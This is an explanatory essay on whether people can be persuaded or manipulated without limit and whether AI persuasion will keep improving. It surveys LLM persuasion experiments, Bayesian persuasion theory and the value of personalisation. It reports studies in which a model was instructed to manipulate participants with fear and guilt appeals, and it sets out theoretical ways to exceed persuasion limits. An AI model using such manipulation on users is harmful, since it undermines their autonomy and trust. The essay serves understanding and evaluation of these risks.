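# Whether People Can Be Manipulated Without Limit, and Whether AI Will Keep Getting Better at It

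## What is meant by a limit on manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Until recently only people and their organisations did this. Now large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do it too. In experiments, they change people's stated opinions and get them to give money to charity. This raises two questions. How much can someone change a person's beliefs, wants or actions if they know enough about that person? And will AI systems keep getting better at persuasion, or will their ability level off?

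People tend to have one of two intuitions about these questions. One, which the economist Bryan Caplan defends, is that no one can talk a person into just anything. The other is that something works on everybody, and a capable enough persuader will find it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, leaned this way in 2023 when he predicted superhuman persuasion before superhuman general intelligence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, rejects the picture of unbeatable persuading machines, but largely because it is hard to get anyone's attention. A limit on getting attention is different from a limit on what words can do to someone who is already listening, so two people can agree that "there is a limit" and mean different things.

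### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Writers define persuasion and manipulation in different ways. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasive language models, use "influence" for anything that changes a person's beliefs or behaviour. They use "persuasion" for influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. This includes both rational persuasion, which relies on open argument and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weak points in how someone decides. Simon uses "persuasion" only for influence that works by giving reasons. Jones and Bergen's broader usage is now common in AI research.

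The phrase "could in principle resist" does not settle by definition whether manipulation has a limit. If every listener gives way in practice, the fact that one of them might have held out does not restrain the persuader.

Manipulation is different from coercion, which Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. A robber with a gun changes the victim's behaviour without offering any reason to think that the robber deserves the money. Threats can also be made in words, so anyone making a claim about what words can do has to specify whether it includes threats. The dispute about AI persuasion mostly concerns influence without threats.

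Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, nagging, making someone doubt their own judgement, and threatening to sulk if they refuse a request. Philosophers have explained such tactics as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, but none of these accounts fits every case well. One influential view holds that manipulation is hidden influence, but people usually notice when they are being nagged. A workable definition is influence that deceives the target (the person someone is trying to influence) or exploits a weakness, instead of offering reasons the target could inspect. The boundary is still unclear, because some tactics, such as threatening to sulk, are close to coercion.

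The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates ordinary manipulation from what it calls global manipulation, in which someone reprograms all or most of a person's mind by brainwashing or direct interference with the brain. The idea comes from the literature on free will. Talk of manipulation "without limit" tends to make people think of the global kind. Researchers who experiment with chatbots study the ordinary kind, and philosophers have done little work on how the two are related.

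### Why experiments measure persuasion

People worry mostly about manipulation, but most of the data measure persuasion. One reason is ethical. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) note that researchers cannot defend doing real harm to participants, so their study used invented investment funds, invented food supplements and small bonuses. A second reason is that the two are hard to separate in a live conversation. As Jones and Bergen observe, a persuader told to change someone's mind is likely to mix honest argument with tricks, and some moves, such as picking only the true facts that help one's case, could count as either. A third is that a ten-point shift on a questionnaire looks the same whether evidence or a lie produced it, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy"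 and avoid the word "manipulative".

Efficacy is whether an attempt at manipulation works, and propensity is how often a model makes one. Researchers measured propensity separately by counting manipulative cues in a model's replies. Across nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, some participants talked with the model Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, finance or health, and others read one-sided information cards. In one version of the conversation, the model had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, it had a covert goal and an explicit instruction not to deceive, but no instruction to manipulate. In the policy conversations, at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, appeared in 30.3% of replies in the first version and 8.8% in the second.

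On policy questions, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. On health questions, explicit instructions to manipulate led more people to change sides, while on finance they strengthened existing views but did not significantly increase changes of side. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. This is only a correlation, and guilt trips may simply be more common when the person is already resisting. Still, the number of manipulative replies is a poor guide to how much people change their views, and a small effect does not rule out attempted manipulation.

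The word "trying" applies only loosely to a machine, and propensity can be measured just by counting behaviour. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion without reference to intent. It gives the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not intend to convince him of this.

### How researchers measure an effect

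Most of the figures in this field come from one basic design. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far people in Britain agreed with a policy by averaging their answers to three questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The study then randomly assigned each person to a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an "active control", which was a chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards everyone answered the same three questions again.

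Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation, so any later difference between them must come from the conversation or from chance. The control group accounts for the drift in people's answers when they see a question twice. It also chats with a machine, so any effect of chatting itself occurs in both groups and cancels out.

Take an invented example, in which 1,600 people rate a plan to close a town centre to cars. Half talk to a persuasive AI and half chat with an AI about cooking. Both groups start at an average of 44. The persuasion group ends at 55 and the cooking group at 46. The persuasive effect is the first change minus the second:

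(55 − 44) − (46 − 44) = 9 points.

The precision of the 9-point estimate depends on how much individual changes vary and how many people took part. Suppose there are 800 people in each group, and individual changes have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points in both. The standard error of the effect is then √(20²/800 + 20²/800) = 1 point, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 7 to 11. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true average effect. With only 50 people in each group, the interval would run from about 1 to 17, a range that includes both a negligible effect and a very large one. Published analyses use regressions that also adjust for factors such as the issue under discussion, but the basic method is still to subtract one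 group's average change from the other's.

Simon illustrates the size of a ten-point shift with a person who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer, chats with the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine.

A scale that stops at 100 also limits the change it can measure. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by at most 5 points, however good the persuader is. Suppose three groups of equal size start at 30, 70 and 95, and three persuaders would add 20, 40 and 80 points respectively to anyone with enough room left on the scale.

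| Starting score | Gain, 20-point persuader | Gain, 40-point persuader | Gain, 80-point persuader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| 70 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 95 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 15 | 25 | 35 |

When the persuader's strength doubles twice, the average gain goes from 15 to 25 to 35. It can't rise further because the average starting score is 65 and the scale ends at 100. The plateau comes from the scale, though on a chart it would look as if people had started to resist. The scale also can't record changes beyond 100. A person who goes from agreeing with a cause to giving up a job for it might score 100 both times.

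Real data show signs of this. In the 2026 experiments, AI beat human persuaders by 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of prior agreement and by 3.7 points among people at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues say that less room for change may partly explain the difference. To avoid the problem, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) chose issues with moderate public support for one part of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Akbulut and colleagues instead count separately the people who moved further in a direction they already leaned and those who crossed the midpoint. This helps but ignores the size of the change, so a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip and a move from 5 to 45 does not.

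### Four different limits

Someone who says that persuasion has a limit might mean a limit on how much effect one contact can have, what share of people a persuader can move, what kinds of act people will agree to, or how long the change lasts. Any one of these limits could exist without the other three.

Experiments mostly test the limit on what one conversation can do. In the first two 2026 studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, one conversation with AI, typically about 14 minutes long, moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points more than the control chat. Even if no single conversation could ever move opinion by more than 15 points, a year of daily conversations could still move it further. If each one added half a point and the effects lasted, 200 of them would move a person from one end of the scale to the other. The 2026 study leaves to future work whether repeated conversations add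 up like this.

It is also hard to tell from an average how many people moved. In the town-centre example, everyone could have shifted by 9 points, or a fifth of the group could have shifted by 45 and the rest not at all. If four in five people were permanently immune to all manipulation and the fifth were permanently open to any of it, there would be a firm limit on the share of people who could be manipulated, but no other limit. That would be much less reassuring to a country with close elections than to someone who expects to be among the four. The closest the 2026 study comes to measuring this share is its finding that 48% of people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking with AI, against 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. That figure counts only people who changed sides in one sitting, and other arguments might have worked on some of the rest.

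The intuition about words is really about a limit on kinds of act. Perhaps a persuader can permanently change anybody's opinion on anything, but no conversation will get a parent to harm their child. Scores on an opinion scale can't test this, and earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. Hackenburg and colleagues did measure one act, which was donating part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked with AI gave away a larger share of the bonus than the control group, by 21.3 percentage points. The money was real, but the stakes were very low.

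Persuasion researchers have long treated duration as a separate factor. Burtell and Woodside trace this to the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, who in 1953 distinguished how long a response lasts from the communicator, the message and the audience. When the 2026 team went back to participants in the opinion studies five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. How reassuring that is depends on the decision at stake. A persuader who could get anyone to do anything, but only until the next morning, could still get someone to empty their bank account that evening. Fading protects people most when they decide later or can reverse their decision, so it helps more against a campaign a year before an election than against a fraudster on the phone.

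### A ceiling in people and a plateau in AI

A ceiling is a limit in people themselves, a level of effect that no improvement in the persuader can exceed. A plateau is a period in which AI's ability to persuade stops rising, for whatever reason. Hackenburg and colleagues distinguished the two in 2025 when they discussed what might slow AI persuasion. They mentioned theories of communication that suggest hard psychological limits on how persuadable people are. Separately, they raised the cost of the computing power that larger models need, and questioned whether people outside a paid survey will sit through long political conversations with an AI.

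AI could stop becoming more persuasive well before it reaches the limit of how far people can be persuaded. Its effect might stay at 12 points because the money for bigger models ran out, even though 30 was possible in that population, and a new training method could start raising it again. AI could also reach the limit and keep gaining influence. If no conversation can shift people by more than 15 points and a system already achieves that, making the system a hundred times cheaper won't increase the effect of each conversation, but it may greatly increase the number of people it talks to. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues describes login and verification checks as an obstacle to reaching the people an AI system is instructed to persuade.

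Comparisons with human persuaders don't show where the limit is either. Burtell and Woodside worry about systems more persuasive than 99% of humans, but that percentage only ranks a system against people. If ordinary people can move listeners 5 points on some task and the best can move them 9, a system that moves them 10 outranks everyone, though it beats the best human by just one point. Its rank doesn't show whether 10 is anywhere near the most that people can be moved.

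A flat line on a chart of successive AI models is hard to interpret. The models may have stopped improving, people may not be able to be influenced any further, or the scale may not be able to register a larger effect. One stronger result on the same task would refute a proposed ceiling, but flat results can't prove one, however many there are, because the claim also covers persuaders that nobody has built yet.

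For example, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated a "maximal-persuasion" estimate from their 2025 experiments. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, and found an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Those people began in the lower half of the scale, with at least 50 points above them, so the scale left room for a larger effect. The estimate is "maximal" only among the combinations the team tried with the models of early 2025, and a better persuader might have moved the same people further.

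## What theory says about how far people can be moved

Economists can calculate an exact limit on how far someone can be persuaded if that person draws correct conclusions from evidence and knows what the persuader wants. Real people aren't like this, and later theorists have worked out which departures from this ideal raise the limit and which lower it. Computer scientists separately study how hard it is to find a persuasive message. Two further arguments, about inconsistent preferences and about how little information passes through a conversation, come up mostly in debates about advanced AI.

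### The limit for a perfect reasoner

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if her belief reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must report the results honestly. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

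If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30 defendants in every 100 who are guilty. His best option is a test that incriminates all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, and the judge convicts all 60, knowing that only about 30 are guilty.

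The prosecutor can't do better than 60, because a perfect reasoner's beliefs after a message must average out to her belief before it. If she expected the investigation to leave her more convinced of guilt on average, she ought to be more convinced already. Call her starting belief p, the belief she needs before she acts t, and the chance that the message gets her there q. Her average belief afterwards is at least q × t, because in the remaining cases it can't fall below zero. That average must equal p, so

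q × t ≤ p, which means q ≤ p / t.

For the prosecutor, this gives 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. He reaches this limit by leaving the judge's belief in guilt at either exactly 50% or zero, so she is never surer than she needs to be to convict.

| Belief before the message | Belief needed to act | Highest possible chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 50% | 60% |
| 30% | 90% | 33% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% |
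| 5% | 90% | 5.6% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.11% |

The bottom row is the closest to a drastic act, where the target thinks the reason for acting is very unlikely to be true and would want to be almost sure of it before acting. The formula doesn't include the persuader's intelligence or eloquence. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a bare recommendation, "convict" or "acquit", can achieve everything a more elaborate signal can.

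This limits how often the persuader succeeds, but one message can still move someone a long way. Conclusive evidence could take the judge from 30% to 100% sure that a defendant is guilty. The limit also depends on the judge and the prosecutor starting from the same belief. When their beliefs differ, a persuader with the truth on their side can reliably persuade someone who starts out wrong. For example, if the judge starts at 30% but 90 in 100 defendants are guilty, an honest and conclusive investigation will lead her to convict those 90.

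Kamenica and Gentzkow also exclude payments and anything else that changes what the judge gains or loses from her verdict. The formula therefore covers changes in what people believe about the facts, but not bribes, threats, or a friendship the target is afraid of losing.

### Targets who reason badly

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) shows that someone who reasons worse than the judge can be either harder or easier to manipulate. The hardest person to manipulate is one who never changes her mind, and the easiest is one who adopts whatever belief the persuader suggests, though both reason badly.

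Less extreme mistakes can also either lower or raise the prosecutor's conviction rate. Suppose the judge moves only half as far as the evidence warrants. To bring her from 30% to 50%, the prosecutor now needs evidence that would justify 70%, so he can convict at most 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%, of defendants. Suppose instead that she neglects base rates, giving too little weight to how likely guilt was before the evidence arrived. In a common formula for this bias, she raises her starting odds to a power below one. With a power of one half, her odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43, become about 0.65. The prosecutor can then incriminate 65% of innocent defendants and still get convictions, for a total conviction rate of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65, or 76%.

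De Clippel and Zhang prove that, for a broad class of biases, whether a bias helps the persuader depends on what the persuader wants and what options the target has. The fact that people are irrational therefore isn't enough to show that the limit is higher for real people than for rational ones.

Bad reasoning can also make a series of messages more persuasive than a single one. A single message can achieve everything a series can with a perfect reasoner, but *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) shows that this isn't true with a judge who neglects base rates. Even an empty message makes her recalculate her belief and neglect the base rate again, so she drifts towards 50%. In the example above, one empty message moves her from 30% to about 40%, and after a well-designed second message she convicts 87% of the time. If every empty message had this effect, enough of them would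 bring her conviction rate close to 100%. They would help far less if she needed to be 90% sure. Even with unlimited empty messages followed by a well-designed one, she would convict only about 38% of the time, compared with 33% for a perfect reasoner.

Repeated messages can also sway judges who update too slowly, but only up to a point. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) considers a judge who starts out 25% sure of guilt, convicts at 50%, and shifts her belief half as far as she should. With one message, the prosecutor can get a third of defendants convicted, compared with half if the judge reasoned perfectly. He can get more convicted with a series of messages, because proof of innocence lowers her belief only to 12.5% when it should lower it to zero. He can keep running tests that are almost always right, and each rare false alarm raises her belief again.

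Azrieli and Das also calculate a cap on the conviction rate. When the defendant is innocent, the judge's belief in guilt can't on average rise above its starting level of 25%, so it can reach 50% for at most half of innocent defendants. If she also convicts everyone who is guilty, the conviction rate is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%. The prosecutor's best strategy may achieve less than that.

The cap disappears if the target treats copies of one message as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a report is twice as likely to appear if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. One such report should raise the judge's belief in his guilt from 30% to 46%. If five newspapers carry the same report and she counts it as five independent ones, her belief rises to 93%. Azrieli and Das cite a proof by Levy and colleagues that a persuader can produce almost any belief in such a target by sending enough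 suitably chosen messages. This result is the closest the theory comes to manipulation without limit, and it holds only if the target never realises that the messages share a source.

How many people make each mistake, and how badly, is an empirical question. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) cites experiments in which people moved too little in response to evidence or neglected base rates, and others that found both underreaction and overreaction. It also points out that earlier models of biased targets mostly assume the persuader knows the bias. Real persuaders usually have to guess it. *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) finds that a persuader who doesn't know the target's starting belief and plans for the worst case has to hedge. The next section covers experiments on personal data, which measure how much it helps to know more about the target.

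### Hidden motives and undetected lies

The judge can protect herself because she knows how the prosecutor designed his test. If she couldn't see the design, his motive would be her best clue to it. Suppose she thinks he is a neutral investigator whose test incriminates only one in ten innocent people. An incriminating result then raises her estimate of the probability of guilt from 30% to 81%, and she convicts. If the test actually incriminates six in seven innocent people, she will convict 90 out of 100 defendants. Had she known the design, the same result would have raised her estimate to only 33%, and she would have acquitted all of them.

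Lies work similarly. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a central bank that sometimes publishes its genuine report and sometimes publishes whatever the country's leader wants. The firm reading the report can't tell which it has, but it knows this happens and discounts what it reads. In the courtroom, suppose a laboratory identifies guilt perfectly, but the prosecutor secretly replaces half of its reports with incriminating ones. Of every 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 35 innocent ones now receive incriminating reports. A judge who knows about the replacements puts these defendants' chance of guilt at 46% and acquits everyone, while a judge who trusts the laboratory completely convicts all 65.

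Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if the target understands the situation, a persuader who can't commit to honest reporting never gains more than one who can. Lying therefore lets a persuader exceed the limit only if the target underestimates how common it is. Finding out how often people notice false claims requires experiments.

A persuader can also influence how the target interprets messages. Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen study this in *Strategic Interpretations*, and De Clippel and Zhang note that such a persuader can sometimes get everything they want. Targets can defend themselves by checking the interpretation. In Ispano (2023), *The perils of a coherent narrative*, the target accepts an explanation of upcoming news only if it correctly predicts how often each kind of news will arrive. The persuader may do better by waiting to see the news and then choosing an explanation that fits it,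 even if the explanations for different news contradict each other.

### Why persuasive messages can be hard to find

So far we have assumed that the persuader knows the best message, but in practice the persuader has to find it. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) studies a persuader who chooses which facts to report from a stock of them. The target believes the reported facts and updates on them without considering why the persuader chose them. The problem is to determine whether any selection of facts would raise the target's belief in a claim to a given level.

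In an invented example, a theft has twelve equally likely suspects: five gardeners, four cooks and three drivers. The thief is a cook, but the persuader wants the police to think it was a gardener, and they will act if they believe a gardener is more likely than not to be the thief. Three true facts are available. The thief is left-handed, which fits two of the gardeners and all four cooks. The thief wears large boots, which fits the same two gardeners, one cook and all three drivers. The thief had a kitchen key, which fits only the cooks.

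| Facts reported | Suspects who still fit | Chance that a gardener did it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 gardeners, 4 cooks, 3 drivers | 42% |
| Left-handed | 2 gardeners, 4 cooks | 33% |
| Large boots | 2 gardeners, 1 cook, 3 drivers | 33% |
| Left-handed and large boots | 2 gardeners, 1 cook | 67% |
| All three | 1 cook | 0% |

A persuader who tested the facts one at a time would reject both of the useful ones, because each on its own makes a gardener look less likely. One fact can change what another implies, so the persuader may have to test combinations, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra fact. Ten facts give about a thousand combinations, and 50 give about a million billion. The police have a much easier job, because they only have to work out who fits the facts they hear.

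Wojtowicz makes this precise with two terms from computer science. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. It is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Wojtowicz argues that persuasion is both, and that persuasive messages are therefore hard to discover but easy to adopt once someone else supplies them. This could explain why people are open to persuasion even when all the facts are public. They could have assembled the argument themselves, but the search would have taken too long.

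Wojtowicz's published proof that persuasion is NP-hard contains a mistake. The proof starts from exact cover, a problem already known to be NP-hard, in which the task is to choose groups from a list so that everyone belongs to exactly one chosen group. It tries to translate any exact cover problem into a persuasion problem, so that a fast method for persuasion would also solve exact cover. Grastien (2025) points out in *Complexity Results of Persuasion* that the translation mistakes groups that have no member common to all of them for groups in which no two share a member.

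The translation also required the target to become completely certain, but Grastien proves that this case is easy to solve. In the theft example, a persuader who wanted certainty could take each gardener and report every fact that fits that gardener. If a cook or a driver still fits all of those facts, reporting fewer of them won't rule that person out either. Grastien then replaces the earlier proof that the general problem is NP-hard with a new one, also based on exact cover.

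On the hardest problems, huge increases in computing power bring a persuader only small gains. If trying every selection of facts were the only method, a machine that checked a billion selections a second would need about 13 days for 50 facts and 40 trillion years for 100. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more facts in the same time. The persuader would still have a large advantage over a target who does no searching.

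Real persuasion problems may be easier than the worst cases, however. If a problem is NP-hard, most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every case, but some cases can still be easy. In one easy case from Wojtowicz, each fact is a measurement and the claim is that the average is high, so the persuader just reports the highest measurements. Dughmi and Xu's *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) likewise shows that the difficulty depends on the details of the problem. In one version of Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, where the target chooses between several actions, calculating the most that the persuader can gain is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem. The calculation is easier when the payoffs from all the actions follow the same probability distribution.

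A persuader also rarely needs the best message, only one that is good enough. Testing drafts on thousands of people may produce one without anyone solving the formal problem. Wojtowicz compares finding a persuasive message to finding a mathematical proof. Mathematicians prove many theorems even though finding a proof is also hard in the worst case.

The theorem is about how hard it is to find a persuasive message, and doesn't limit what a message can do once found. That difficulty could stop AI from getting more persuasive, but it can't establish a limit on how far people can be moved. Unlimited computing power won't help if no selection of facts would convince the target, but if one would, a persuader could find it with a lucky guess.

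### The argument from inconsistent preferences

Some people who expect AI to become extremely persuasive argue that it could exploit inconsistencies in people's preferences without needing to change their beliefs. The standard illustration is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers Paris to Madrid, Rome to Paris, and Madrid to Rome, and will pay £10 to swap any holiday for one they like better. They hold a ticket to Madrid. A dealer swaps it for Paris, then Paris for Rome, and then Rome for Madrid, taking £10 each time. The customer agreed to every trade and is back with the original ticket, £30 poorer. If nothing changes, the dealer can keep going until the customer has no money left.

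On this view, an AI that understood a person well enough could find many such inconsistencies and use them to lead the person, one agreeable step at a time, to an outcome they would never have chosen. Kamenica and Gentzkow's limit wouldn't prevent this, because the AI wouldn't have to mislead the person about the facts.

The usual reply is that people notice and stop. By the second time round, the customer can see that they hold the same ticket and have less money. They may decide that they don't prefer Madrid to Rome, or refuse to trade with that dealer again. They then lose £10 for each trade they made before noticing. A dealer could delay this by spreading the trades over months, or by using a chain of fifty swaps instead of three. But the customer's preferences can also change in that time, and each extra swap gives them another chance to refuse.

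Whether the money pump works on real people is an empirical matter. It depends on whether they have circular preferences about things that matter to them, whether those preferences persist while someone is exploiting them, and whether the persuader can find them before the target does.

Even if the answers all favour the persuader, a money pump can only move someone among the options their preferences already cycle through. A person who keeps trading between three holidays may lose a lot of money, but it doesn't follow that the persuader could get them to hurt their child. That would require a chain of preferences leading to the act, and some people may not have one.

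### The argument from narrow channels

Sceptics reply that being very intelligent doesn't help a persuader much if it gets too little information and can say too few words. Even the best doctor, allowed only three yes-or-no questions, can distinguish at most eight conditions. Caplan similarly says that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself.

How much a persuader knows about a person limits the chance of choosing the right message, and this limit is easy to calculate. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common types of people, each type responds to a different message, and the persuader gets one try. If the persuader has only the answers to five yes-or-no questions, there are 32 possible sets of answers, so the persuader can match the right message to at most 32 types. The chance of success is therefore at most 3.2%, however intelligent the persuader is. Ten answers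 would be enough to tell all 1,000 types apart if the persuader knew which questions to ask.

The arithmetic is certain, but it rests on assumptions about people that need testing. If one message works on nearly everyone, the persuader needs no information about the target. If people fall into about 100 types, seven yes-or-no answers could be enough to identify someone's type. The argument also assumes that the persuader has to plan everything in advance. Human behaviour may be like the weather, where small errors grow until long-range prediction fails, and extra intelligence would then soon stop helping. But in a conversation the persuader learns from every reply and can correct course. Someone who exchanges 500 words a day with a chatbot exchanges more than 180,000 in a year, about the length of two novels.

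A short message can't teach anyone much, but it can still have a large effect by acting on existing beliefs. "Your house is on fire" is only five words long, and it will get most people out of bed. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, the prosecutor achieves as much as he can with one word because the judge trusts the process that produced it. Azrieli and Das note that economists have also modelled persuaders who face a limit on how quickly they can pass on information. How much a few words can do depends heavily on what the target already believes and whom they trust. The argument that a narrow channel limits persuasion is therefore strongest for a stranger who can send only one short message, and weaker for an assistant that someone has consulted every day for years.

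## How much it helps to know the person

A persuader who knew everything about someone could get them to do anything only if the data predicted how that person would behave, the prediction showed which message would work on them, and such a message existed. A shop might know a customer's age, income and politics and still not know which of its ten advertisements would work on her. If she would ignore all ten, even perfect knowledge of her wouldn't help the shop choose one that works.

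### What the knowledge is worth

Personalisation means fitting a message to facts about the individual target. A persuader who knows nothing about anyone can still send everybody the message that works best on average, so personalisation is worth only what it adds to that:

gain = (average effect if each person gets their own best message) − (average effect of the best single message).

Personalising a message helps only if people differ in which message moves them most. Suppose an argument about cost moves half of a town by 10 points and the other half by 4, while an argument about health does the reverse. Sending everyone the same argument moves the town by 7 points on average. Sending each person the argument that works better on them moves it by 10, a gain of 3 points. If the cost argument worked better on everybody, personalising would gain nothing, even if that argument moved some people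 by 30 points and others by 1.

Suppose a persuader has ten messages that are equally good on average. The effect of each message varies between people on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and knowing someone's response to one message doesn't help predict their response to another. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, so perfectly predicting each person's best message adds 1.54 × 2, or about 3.1 points. Real predictions are less accurate. If their correlation with the true effects is 0.3, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, the gain falls to 0.3 × 3.1, or about 0.9 points.

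| Number of messages | Gain with perfect knowledge | Gain with a correlation of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.7 | 2.9 |

The gain grows slowly because a new message helps only the people for whom it beats all the others. The eleventh message is the best one for 1 person in 11, and the thousandth for 1 in 1,000. Better predictions help much more. With ten messages, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the gain to 1.8 points. At 0.3, a persuader would need nearly 600 messages to do as well.

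The gain also shrinks when one message is stronger than the rest. With two equally good messages, perfect knowledge of the person adds 1.1 points. If one message is 4 points stronger on average, perfect knowledge adds only 0.1 points, because the weaker message is the better choice for just 8% of people.

### How well data predicts people

Computers can infer a lot about people from small amounts of data. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) cites evidence that language models can infer someone's political preferences from a single tweet. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) cites a study in which a computer with 300 of a person's Facebook likes judged their personality more accurately than their spouse did. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used essays written by people born in Britain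 in 1958 to make predictions about them, and the predictions were about as accurate as expert assessments or better.

Predicting what will happen to people is harder. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which reported its results in 2020, teams competed to predict six outcomes in the lives of American families, including eviction, losing a job and taking part in job training. As *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* describes, 160 teams entered, and the organisers scored them on data the teams hadn't seen. Some teams started from social theory and others from large numbers of variables. Even the best predictions were poor, and only slightly better than a simple model's. To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, later interviewed 40 families from the underlying study.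 They suggest that the reasons may apply broadly.

This is a problem for a persuader whose plan depends on predicting where someone will be in several years. An eviction can depend on a landlord's decision or a sudden illness, which no data about the family's past would contain. A person's reaction to the next message depends much less on outside events, so it could be easier to predict than the course of their life. But knowing someone's personality or politics doesn't necessarily show which message will persuade them, and researchers have to test that separately.

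### Experiments with tailored messages

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, such as their age, religion and party. (Personalisation in politics is usually called "microtargeting".) GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four political issues. One group read messages tailored to between one and nine of their facts, a second read generic messages, a third read messages tailored to false facts, and a control group read nothing. The table gives each group's difference from the control group in points.

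| Issue | Tailored to true facts | Generic | Tailored to false facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| China sanctions | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| NATO support | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The average difference between the tailored and generic messages could be due to chance, but on China and NATO the tailored messages did significantly worse. A persuader who predicted people's reactions well would have avoided this by sending the generic message to anyone it suited best. GPT-4 may have dropped arguments that appeal to almost everyone in favour of ones it wrongly expected to suit the reader. Each extra fact about the reader added 0.13 points on average, which wasn't significantly different from zero.

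Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may simply have broad appeal. They also suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what demographic groups believe, or write in stereotypes because it reduces each group to its most common opinion. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with two critics that their result doesn't rule out AI benefiting from personalisation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues also found, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), that customised messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

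In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation in conversations and gave the models better information about each person. In the simplest version, the model was given the person's starting score on the issue and their written explanation of it. In other versions, they added nine facts, including party, political knowledge and trust in AI. They either trained the persuading model on conversations that included these facts, or trained a second model to use them when picking the most persuasive of 12 or 20 draft replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points overall (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. The average effect of the conversations was 9.4 points, about twenty times as large.

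This comparison leaves out what a model learns during the conversation. If someone mentions that their mother has waited a year for a hip operation, even an unpersonalised model learns something more useful than their age. The experiments measured only the effect of having information in advance, so the total effect of knowing the person may be larger than 0.43 points.

In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) found an advantage from personalisation, using existing messages instead of writing new ones. They first tested messages about two policies on more than 23,000 people, according to MIT News. In a second phase with more than 5,000 people, described by MIT Sloan, they compared a random advertisement, the best single advertisement, and one that a machine-learning model chose for each person. Personalisation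 helped much more on one policy than on the other. Targeting by one attribute, such as age or ideology, worked as well as targeting by several.

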